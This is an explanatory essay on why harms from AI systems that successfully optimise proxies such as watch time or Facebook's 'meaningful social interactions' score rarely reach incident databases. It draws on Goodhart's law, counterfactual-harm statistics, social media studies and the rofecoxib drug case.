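# Why proxy optimisation failures are underrepresented in AI incident databases and reporting regimes

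## What a proxy optimisation failure is and how a harm reaches the incident record

Engineers build or train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to increase a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an intended outcome that is harder to measure. A video service trains its recommendation software to increase watch time as a proxy for user satisfaction, and a health programme may choose patients for extra care using predicted cost as a proxy for medical need. A proxy optimisation failure is harm that arises because a system increases its proxy while the intended outcome stagnates or worsens.

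The word "successfully" distinguishes these failures from malfunctions, which are departures from specified behaviour, such as crashes, outages or wrong classifications. Both can hurt people, and both must go through the same steps before anyone outside the company can look them up, but malfunctions get through those steps more easily.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a video app with 50 million users change the ranking, the part of the software that decides which video comes next, and watch time rises by 5%. Over the following months, the share of users with clinical insomnia rises from 10% to 10.4%, an increase of 200,000 people. In this example the ranking change caused the whole increase, though in a real case someone would have to prove that. No component has failed. The company treated watch time as a sign of how well the app served its users, but the change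 that raised watch time also harmed many of them.

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is a useful comparison. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other firms' sites, published a detailed account of it (Cloudflare, 2025). The company uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a web request comes from a person or a bot, and the model reads a file of about 60 input features. A database change filled that file with duplicate rows and pushed it past the software's limit of 200 features. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

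The outage clearly departed from specification, because the file exceeded a limit that engineers had written into the code, whereas the video app's ranking worked as its engineers had specified.

The outage also had a start time, known to within eight minutes. Cloudflare's text puts the first failures at 11:20, and its timeline puts them at 11:28. The ranking change has a launch date too, but its harm builds up afterwards, as one person after another sleeps badly.

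Cloudflare could identify the customers who were affected. Those on its newer traffic software got errors, and those on the older version got wrong bot scores, which mattered only if they used the scores to block visitors. In the video app's case, 5 million of the 5.2 million people with insomnia would have had it anyway. The ranking caused the other 200,000 cases, but nobody can tell which people those are. On these figures alone, the odds are 25 to 1 against the ranking being the cause of any given person's insomnia.

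An automated test caught Cloudflare's problem at 11:31, and staff opened an incident call four minutes later. The video company's dashboard shows watch time rising, as everyone wanted, so no alarm goes off.

Some malfunctions are much harder to notice than this one. A classifier that wrongly flags one person in a thousand may run for months before anyone complains. But somebody can still check it against a specification, and each error involves a particular person.

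### Goodhart's law

The idea is older than modern AI. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It also retells a case from French-colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty on rat tails and rat catchers began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed.

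Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which the video app can illustrate:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the videos with the longest watch times include some that hold people for reasons other than quality.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as it might if an hour of viewing a day goes with satisfaction and five hours do not.
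- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy by a route that does not run through the goal, as autoplay may lengthen sessions without giving anyone something better to watch.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when video makers pad their clips.

A gap between proxy and outcome is not always harmful, so it is not enough on its own to make a proxy optimisation failure. Manheim and Garrabrant regard some gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random, normally distributed noise. If the goal is also normally distributed, is independent of the noise and has the same variance, a video that scores 10 points above average on M will be, on average, 5 points above average on G. Choosing such videos still improves the outcome on average, but by half as much as the proxy suggests.

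*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. These correspond roughly to "stagnates" and "worsens" in the definition above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Where very large discrepancies are not vanishingly rare, optimising the measure further can be counterproductive. The extremal variant is also hard to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up, so a proxy that passed its early checks may fail later with little warning.

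This mathematics does not establish how often deployed systems end up in the harmful region. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real-world case studies and argues that the online environment and current business practices aggravate the problem. Case studies can show that such failures happen, but one would want a systematic record to measure how often. The obvious places to look for one are the public collections of AI incidents.

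### Databases and legal reporting

Four collections come up repeatedly in this field, and they do not share one definition of an incident.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, and human editors review them and group them by event. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. When editors cannot tie a hazard or pattern to such an event, they file it separately as an "issue".

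The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is an independent public-interest collection. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

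The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes. It gathers no incidents of its own, so any harm missing from the AIID is also missing from the Tracker.

Incident databases collect what is already public, and nobody has to send them anything. A reporting law specifies which companies it binds, sets a reporting trigger (the condition that obliges someone to file a report) and usually fixes a deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal definitions tend to be narrower than those of the databases because they determine obligations and liabilities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the EU's AI Act nor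 the California and New York laws on frontier AI developers require public disclosure of the reports. A company can therefore comply in full without creating a public record that researchers could find.

### The six-stage funnel

Mengesha and colleagues picture the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters in sequence:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it.
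2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

Biases at the different stages multiply. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six stages let through 80% of harms, about 26% would reach the incident record. If the rate at any one stage fell to 1%, only about 0.3% would.

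Mengesha and colleagues give no measured pass rates for the filters, so the funnel can suggest which kinds of harm are likely to go missing, but not how many have. One of their case studies gives a rough sense of scale. It looks at how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations where US users sought support. They found 12 matching entries in the AIID for 2025, six of them about individual people. Using OpenAI's published percentages and web traffic figures, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. The ratio is not a rate of missed incidents, because the estimate applies one company's data to a whole industry and a bad reply is not the same as an injury. It does show how little of a private, dispersed kind of harm appears as separate entries.

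In their account, a harm is likely to be included if it is acute, dramatic, novel and unmistakably caused by AI. Its victims are individuals with resources and a voice, usually English-speaking, and it involves a regulated sector or a fashionable topic. Their examples include a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates and a chatbot's shocking output that goes viral. They give a medium chance to harms that people can detect but that are difficult to attribute or get disclosed, such as algorithmic bias revealed through lawsuits.

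Harm is unlikely to reach the incident record when it is slow, subtle, chronic, diffuse or systemic, especially where it falls on marginalised or remote populations, where those who know about it have reasons to keep quiet, and where no institution keeps a record. The paper illustrates this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

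The video app fits neither profile neatly. It is a consumer product with a huge audience, and if it operates in English, many of its users could make themselves heard. But the harm is slow and diffuse, which is enough for it to be missed at several stages.

Detection is the first. The company measures viewing and has no particular reason to measure sleep. A user can notice her own insomnia but not a rise in the rate of insomnia from 10% to 10.4%. For ordinary failures, people often catch what automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that the companies involved may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, so detection depends entirely on reports from those affected. In this case, the people affected cannot report the harm because they do not know that the app has affected them.

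Even if a health survey did pick up the rise, it would be hard to attribute it to the ranking change, because work, money worries and other apps could also explain it. The existing records would not settle the question. The insomnia appears only in a doctor's notes, and the ranking change and 5% gain appear only in the company's log of the experiment, so neither record describes a harm caused by AI, even though both survive.

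The company is best placed to connect the two, but to do so it would have to look for damage in a result that it had counted as a success. Disclosure is therefore the third likely point of loss. An outside researcher or a journalist might make the connection instead. Capture would then be comparatively easy, because a striking study about a popular app tends to attract press coverage, which the databases depend on.

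A database could still exclude the harm as out of scope. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so it can include harm from a system that works as designed. The AIID's editors want a specific event, though, and they file an aggregate study as an issue rather than an incident if it identifies no individual cases. The AIID can also exclude an outage at this stage, since by default it leaves out routine downtime with no documented consequences. Unlike the outage, a harm like the insomnia would not reach this stage until somebody had found the extra 200,000 cases and traced them to the ranking, so a broader definition would help only after that.

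## Recognising harm when there is no baseline to compare with

To find the 200,000 extra cases of insomnia in the video-app example, investigators need to know how many people would have slept badly if the company had left the ranking alone. This number is the counterfactual baseline, the level of harm there would have been without the system or with a different objective. Nobody can observe it directly, and nobody can infer it from individual cases when the harm is already common. Checking the ranking against its specification would not reveal the extra cases either.

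### Why the cases look ordinary

Suppose a family doctor has 2,000 patients, who all use the app. She would expect about 200 to have insomnia before the ranking change and about 208 afterwards. Chance could easily move the figure by 13 in either direction, so she could not distinguish an increase of eight from normal variation. Each of the 208 would also have a familiar explanation, such as a new baby or night shifts.

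A hundred cases of a rare disease can be easier to spot than 200,000 cases of a common one. If the change had instead caused 100 cases of a disease that normally affects one person in a million each year, doctors would see 150 cases in a year among the app's 50 million users, rather than the expected 50. Specialists would probably notice and start asking what their patients had in common.

A large enough comparison would still reveal the insomnia. A researcher would need roughly 90,000 people on the new ranking and another 90,000 on the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between insomnia rates of 10% and 10.4% at the usual 5% significance level. The company could arrange this fairly easily because, unlike a sleep clinic, it decides which users get which ranking.

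### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is already a comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would, on balance, have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a quantity that a statistician can calculate, given a causal model of the situation. Where the possible outcomes are discrete, their formula is:

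h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action somebody took, x is the context and y is what happened to the person affected. The symbol ā stands for a default action, y* for an outcome she might have had under that default, and U for how good an outcome is for her. The formula adds up how much better off she would have been under each possible y*, weighted by the probability of that y* given what actually happened. The "max" counts any y* that would have been no better for her as zero, which stops benefits from cancelling harms.

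In their medical example, half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a trial that counts only deaths would show no difference between them. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is zero.

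The same distinction applies to the video app. A net rise of 200,000 cases could mean that the ranking gave 200,000 people insomnia and relieved nobody, or that it gave 700,000 people insomnia and relieved 500,000 others. The insomnia rate is the same in both cases, but the harm on this definition is more than three times as large in the second.

The formula requires a default action but does not supply one. Richens and colleagues regard this as a strength, because everyday judgements of harm also depend on an unstated comparison. In one of their examples, a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. The natural comparison is with the required treatment, so the doctor's omission harmed the patient. A bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed them.

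For the video app there are at least three plausible baselines. The table adds two invented rates to the example.

| Baseline | Insomnia rate under the baseline | Effect of the new ranking (10.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| No app at all | 10.6% | 100,000 fewer cases |
| The previous ranking | 10.0% | 200,000 more cases |
| The best available objective | 9.7% | 350,000 more cases |

The assumption in the first row is that, without the app, some users would spend their evenings on something even worse for sleep. In the last row, it is that engineers could have trained the ranking on a better proxy, such as whether users said the next morning that they were glad they had watched. All three rows can be true at once, so the company could say that its product improves the nation's sleep, and a critic could say that 350,000 people lose sleep because of it.

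The previous ranking is the easiest baseline to defend, since the company made a particular change and could reverse it. It is less useful when the intended outcome merely stagnates. If watch time rises and users are exactly as satisfied as before, a comparison with the previous ranking shows no harm, and only a comparison with a better objective can show what they missed. But the company can then argue, as a bystander might, that it had no duty to use the better objective and so only failed to provide a benefit. The measured difference means little until someone decides, on grounds other than statistics, what the company owed its users.

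*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition based on a default level of wellbeing. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if that action, rather than some alternative, causes her to end up below that level. This removes the need to choose a default action, but someone must choose the default level, and the causal condition still requires a comparison with other actions the agent could have taken. Richens and colleagues also object that the definition counts too many people as causing harm. In their counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would still have died, yet as Richens and colleagues read the rival definition, it counts the officer's decision as harmful.

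### From a population rate to a single case

An agreed baseline does not settle whether the ranking caused any particular person's insomnia. Epidemiologists start from the relative risk (RR), the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. With the previous ranking as the baseline, the app's relative risk is 10.4 / 10, or 1.04.

Now assume that the exposed and unexposed groups are alike in other respects, and that the ranking did not spare anyone insomnia they would otherwise have had. Of every 1,000 users, 104 have insomnia, and 100 of those would have had it anyway. The share of cases that the ranking caused is therefore 4 / 104, or about 3.8%. Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction, and in general it is:

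(exposed rate − unexposed rate) / exposed rate = (RR − 1) / RR

If nothing else distinguishes one patient from another, 3.8% is also the probability that the ranking caused a given patient's insomnia (odds of 25 to 1 against). This probability is (RR − 1)/RR, so it exceeds one half only if RR exceeds 2. With a 10% background rate, the ranking would have to give more than 5 million additional users insomnia before any of them could conclude from these figures that it was more likely than not the cause.

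The threshold of 2 has a long history in civil courts, which often ask whether something is more likely than not. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes the 1994 edition of the US judges' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which gives "a relative risk greater than 2.0" as the threshold. According to the blog, defence lawyers in cases about toxic substances quickly began to argue that claimants had to meet it. Reporting laws, including the EU's AI Act, have their own causal tests, but the same arithmetic affects any test applied to one person at a time.

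A low relative risk does not disprove causation, so the rule is weaker than it looks. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate this with a trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. The probability that aspirin cured her depends on how many people would recover with aspirin but not without it. That group is at most 30% of people, since only 30% recover with aspirin, and at least 18%, since at most 12% would have recovered regardless. Dividing by the 30% who recover with aspirin gives a probability between 60% and 100%.

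Enrolling more people in a trial cannot narrow this range, because nobody both takes and does not take the aspirin. The answer would be exactly 60% if the treatment never made anyone worse off, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Dawid and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, perhaps too strong, and point out that data can never confirm it.

For the video app, the same reasoning gives a range from 3.8% to 100%. The rates alone do not rule out the top of that range, although it is absurd, because it would require the ranking to cure everyone who would otherwise have had insomnia and cause it in an entirely different 10.4% of users. The 3.8% is therefore a minimum, and it becomes an estimate only with the added assumption. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point for judges and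 recommends weighing the figure alongside the other evidence about the claimant.

Counting cases can also miss harm that happens earlier than it otherwise would have. Someone who would have developed insomnia in June may develop it in February because of the ranking, and a researcher who counts cases in July will find no excess. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. The first exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but also before it ends. Both people in the second pair survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure shortened a life.

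*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if it made the outcome happen sooner, so the problem is legal as well as statistical. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, from the wider group of all cases to which the exposure contributed. The attributable fraction measures only the excess cases, so it can greatly understate the share of cases that the exposure helped cause. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* draws on this work to argue that proof does not require a relative risk above 2, except under biological assumptions that nobody has established for any important disease.

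Some objections would make individual claims even harder to prove. A relative risk is an estimate, and *Causality and Association* (2007) reports a proposal to require that the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval exceed 2.

For software, the most practical objection is that an average can conceal a group at much higher risk. Suppose all 200,000 extra cases occur among the 1% of users who watch after midnight. Of these 500,000 people, 50,000 would have had insomnia anyway, so 250,000 now have it. The relative risk in this group is 5, and the ranking caused at least 80% of its cases, while the relative risk for all users is still 1.04. Dawid and colleagues show formally that such information about individuals can narrow the range. A company that logs viewing times could do this calculation if it also had data on sleep, but the late-night viewers could not do it themselves.

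Occupational medicine has faced this problem for longer. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* sets out a procedure in which experts first check whether good population studies link an exposure to a disease. If none do, the experts do not try to attribute individual cases. If some do, they estimate the size of the effect and divide responsibility among work and other causes. Nobody has done such studies for most ranking changes, so a user who suspects that her app harmed her has none to cite.

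### Studies that built a baseline

Facebook's early history provided a baseline by accident. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges over the next two and a half years. Students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) reconstructed the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of the site's front page, and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

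Braghieri and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had stayed the same. If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, any extra deterioration in the first group is Facebook's effect. The early colleges were more selective and their students reported worse mental health to begin with, so parallel trends cannot be taken for granted. Braghieri and colleagues checked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived and tried several other estimators.

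Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers put this at about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equate it to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. That makes the relative risk about 27/25, or 1.08, and the attributable fraction about 7%. Even with hundreds of thousands of responses and a clear effect, this simple calculation would not make Facebook the probable cause of any one student's depression. The survey also did not ask whether students used Facebook, so the researchers knew only whether a student's college had access.

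This evidence concerns a platform and is of little use for judging an objective. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friends but no feed of content. Ranking therefore could not have caused the harm. Braghieri and colleagues think the site made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, and caution that their estimates cannot show the effects of features added later. All the survey responses had been collected by spring 2008, and their paper appeared in 2022.

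Experimenters can also create a baseline by paying people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their index of subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to users who stayed on. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reported smaller gains from a larger experiment around the 2020 election, with improvements of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram relative to users who left for only one week.

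Random assignment makes these experiments stronger in one respect than a comparison of colleges, but participants know whether they have left the platform and that they are being paid. Braghieri and colleagues note that the main sample in the 2020 paper included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to give it up for a month. A more basic limitation is that a person who leaves alone still lives among people who use the platform, so she misses invitations to the parties her friends organise there. The college study measured what happened when a whole community gained access, including any effect on students who never joined.

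*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) shows that whether a product appears harmful can depend on the baseline. In experiments with US college students, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students stayed on, but was willing to pay $28 to have the other students' accounts deactivated along with their own. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. TikTok therefore benefits its users compared with leaving while others stay, but makes them worse off compared with a campus without TikTok. A company that looks at usage will see only the first comparison, as will a regulator who takes continued use as a sign that people are content.

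None of these studies isolates the effect of the ranking. The best-known attempt to do so came from a collaboration between academics and Meta around the 2020 US election. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that critics of ranking algorithms had proposed returning to chronological order to reduce polarisation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by giving a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The comparison group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

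Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Political attitudes barely changed in this experiment or in a companion experiment in which 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that the researchers had found "limited evidence" of effects on political attitudes and behaviour off the platform. One could reasonably have concluded that Facebook's ranking protected users from misinformation.

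But Meta changed the ordinary feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, designed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a different dataset from Meta, the paper found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the algorithmic feed fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

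As a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed during the experiment was about 59. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The ordinary ranking would still have had a lower share than the chronological feed, by 22% rather than 41%, but it would have shown users about a third more untrustworthy content than the emergency version that Meta had already built.

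These figures are only illustrative. The two papers define untrustworthy sources differently, and the period that Bagchi and colleagues identify, which began on 3 November, covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Bagchi and colleagues also suspect that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate. Still, much as in the table above, the same ranking looks protective compared with one baseline and harmful compared with another, and the company had been running the alternative that makes it look harmful. Some Facebook employees claimed, in interviews and internal documents cited in the same paper, that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

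The original paper had already acknowledged that comparison with a different ranking system might have produced different results, and Guess and colleagues answered the criticism in a letter that *Science* published online. The random assignment was sound, so the experiment measures the difference between a chronological feed and the one Meta was running that autumn, but the result cannot safely be generalised to the feed people use in other years. What the researchers knew about the changes is disputed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said they did not discuss the changes widely, and Meta said it had been open about the measures, according to Courthouse News.

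Outsiders have since found a way to reduce this dependence. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Changing how many hostile partisan posts people saw shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Because the extension worked on top of X's feed, a change to X's ranking would have reached both the treated and untreated groups. But ten days is too short to find a harm that takes months to build up, and a browser extension does not work in the phone app.

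### The precedent of rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib is a well-documented case of a drug causing a serious harm that was hard to recognise because it was already common. Merck began selling it in the United States in 1999, under the name Vioxx, as a treatment for arthritis. It was gentler on the stomach than older drugs, as intended, but it also raised the risk of heart attacks.

Drug regulators rely partly on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect that a drug has injured someone. These reports work well for detecting strange or rare reactions. A heart attack in a 68-year-old with arthritis is neither strange nor rare, and a doctor can explain it by age, blood pressure or smoking without suspecting a painkiller. The reports that do arrive give regulators a count of cases, but not a reliable figure for how many people took the drug or how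 many of them would have had a heart attack anyway.

The first strong signal came from the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that rofecoxib was harmless. The trial had no group that took neither drug, so its results could not rule this out.

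The APPROVe trial, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon, eventually provided a baseline by giving some of its 2,586 participants a placebo instead of the drug. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its launch.

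A relative risk of 1.92 gives an attributable fraction of 48%. On the simple rule, a patient from that trial who had a heart attack on rofecoxib could not quite show that the drug had probably caused it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to attributable fractions of 16% to 68%, so the trial is compatible with very different answers for an individual patient. The evidence was still enough to take the drug off the market worldwide, because that decision did not require identifying which patients had been harmed.

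The precedent fits the video app imperfectly, because rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk and a trial of that size would have missed a relative risk of 1.04. But online companies routinely randomise users when they test a change, without having to recruit patients and pay for a trial as drug makers do. The video company already had two comparable groups when it found that the new ranking raised watch time by 5%. If it had kept one group on the old ranking as a holdout for several months and asked people in both groups how they were sleeping, it could have looked for the extra insomnia directly.

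## Why firms do not report their own success metric as a failure

Suppose the video company did keep a holdout, and one of its analysts found that people on the new ranking were sleeping worse. She would still have to convince her managers that a launch they had counted as a success was doing harm, and the managers would then have to tell someone outside the company. Several incentives discourage this, even before anyone looks for harm.

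### Alarms that respond to falls

Engineers usually set automatic alerts on a company's most important metric, because a sudden fall often means that something has broken. If the video app stopped loading in Brazil, watch time there would drop and an engineer would get a message within minutes. The new ranking raised watch time, so it would not trigger this kind of alert. An alert for sharp movements in either direction would help little, because the engineer on duty would attribute the rise to the launch. In a proxy optimisation failure, the system looks healthier as it gets better at raising its proxy.

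Companies seldom publish their alert rules, so the public evidence for this is indirect. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares on Facebook had declined through 2017. Several teams studied the decline but never fully explained it, and the company responded by overhauling its News Feed. According to KEYT, an internal research note from November 2019 credited a new metric introduced in the overhaul with quickly helping the engagement problem. If the overhaul was also doing harm, engagement figures would not have shown it.

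A more direct example appears in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from US school districts suing Meta (Facebook's parent company), TikTok, Snap and Google. It quotes a Meta employee who wrote that the feed's ranking consistently distributed suicide and self-injury content to teenagers "and nobody has noticed". The quotation illustrates the problem, although the plaintiffs chose it to support their case.

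A firm can still detect harm when its success metric improves as the harm grows. Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users, and they saw signs of trouble within months of the overhaul. The company's response to those signs is a good test of the other incentives.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. The change was therefore meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The proxy was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

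According to Hagey and Horwitz, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Before multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes and two significant comments would score 260, while an inflammatory article with 10 likes and 20 furious comments would score 610. A comment from someone who hated a post could still push it to more people.

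In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent declined, as the company had predicted. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

People who wrote the posts also warned Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed the company in autumn 2018 to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. One of his examples, a list mocking white people, had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook had classed every comment as significant, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes.

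In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. This adaptation is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

These sources had their own interests. BuzzFeed had lost traffic since the change, and a party that runs negative campaigns has good reason to blame an algorithm for them. The change also did some good, since one internal memo found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful and that these posts were more trustworthy. No one had a baseline for how angry political debate would have been without MSI. Still, a team of Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics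 and news.

One remedy, which a Facebook data scientist suggested in April 2019, was to reduce the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed from user to user. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020.

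Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but doubted that the company could apply it broadly. She wrote that the company would not launch the change if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

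Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of News Feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team for this. He said the company had made the 2021 change because the downsides of engagement metrics now outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He was right about the long trend, but the researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded anger.

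The AI Incident Database lists Hagey and Horwitz's article as a 2021 press report. The article appeared more than three and a half years after Zuckerberg's announcement, and the account came from journalists with internal documents rather than from a report by Facebook.

### What a remedy costs

The condition in Stepanov's memo used the proxy to judge fixes to the proxy. A change that stopped rewarding posts for angry comments could fail the launch test because it worked, since it would probably lower a score that counted those comments.

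The same kind of metric affects revenue as well as launch decisions. Meta earns substantially all its revenue from advertising and must maintain or increase users and engagement to keep that revenue, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Replacing Facebook's chronological feed with a ranked one increased daily time in the app by 40%, according to an internal document in the plaintiffs' brief. Another message celebrates a ranking team that had raised the number of daily users by 0.1% every half-year, and notes that this brings in revenue. If bonuses depend on such gains, an engineer who reports that a gain was harmful puts her colleagues' bonuses at risk, and perhaps her own.

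Suppose the video app earned $1 billion a year from advertising before the change, and that its revenue rises in step with watch time. A manager could then calculate that going back to the old ranking would cost $50 million a year, or $250 for each of the 200,000 cases of insomnia it would prevent. Many people would pay that much to sleep properly, but the company would bear the whole cost of a benefit that goes to its users.

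Cloudflare had different incentives after its 2025 outage. Nobody at the company had wanted the oversized file, and repairing the fault restored the service that customers paid for. A detailed public account could reassure them. If the video company published a similar account of its ranking, it would have to admit that managers had chosen the objective, seen the gain and kept it. Readers would want to know why the company had not reversed that decision sooner.

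### When a finding becomes evidence

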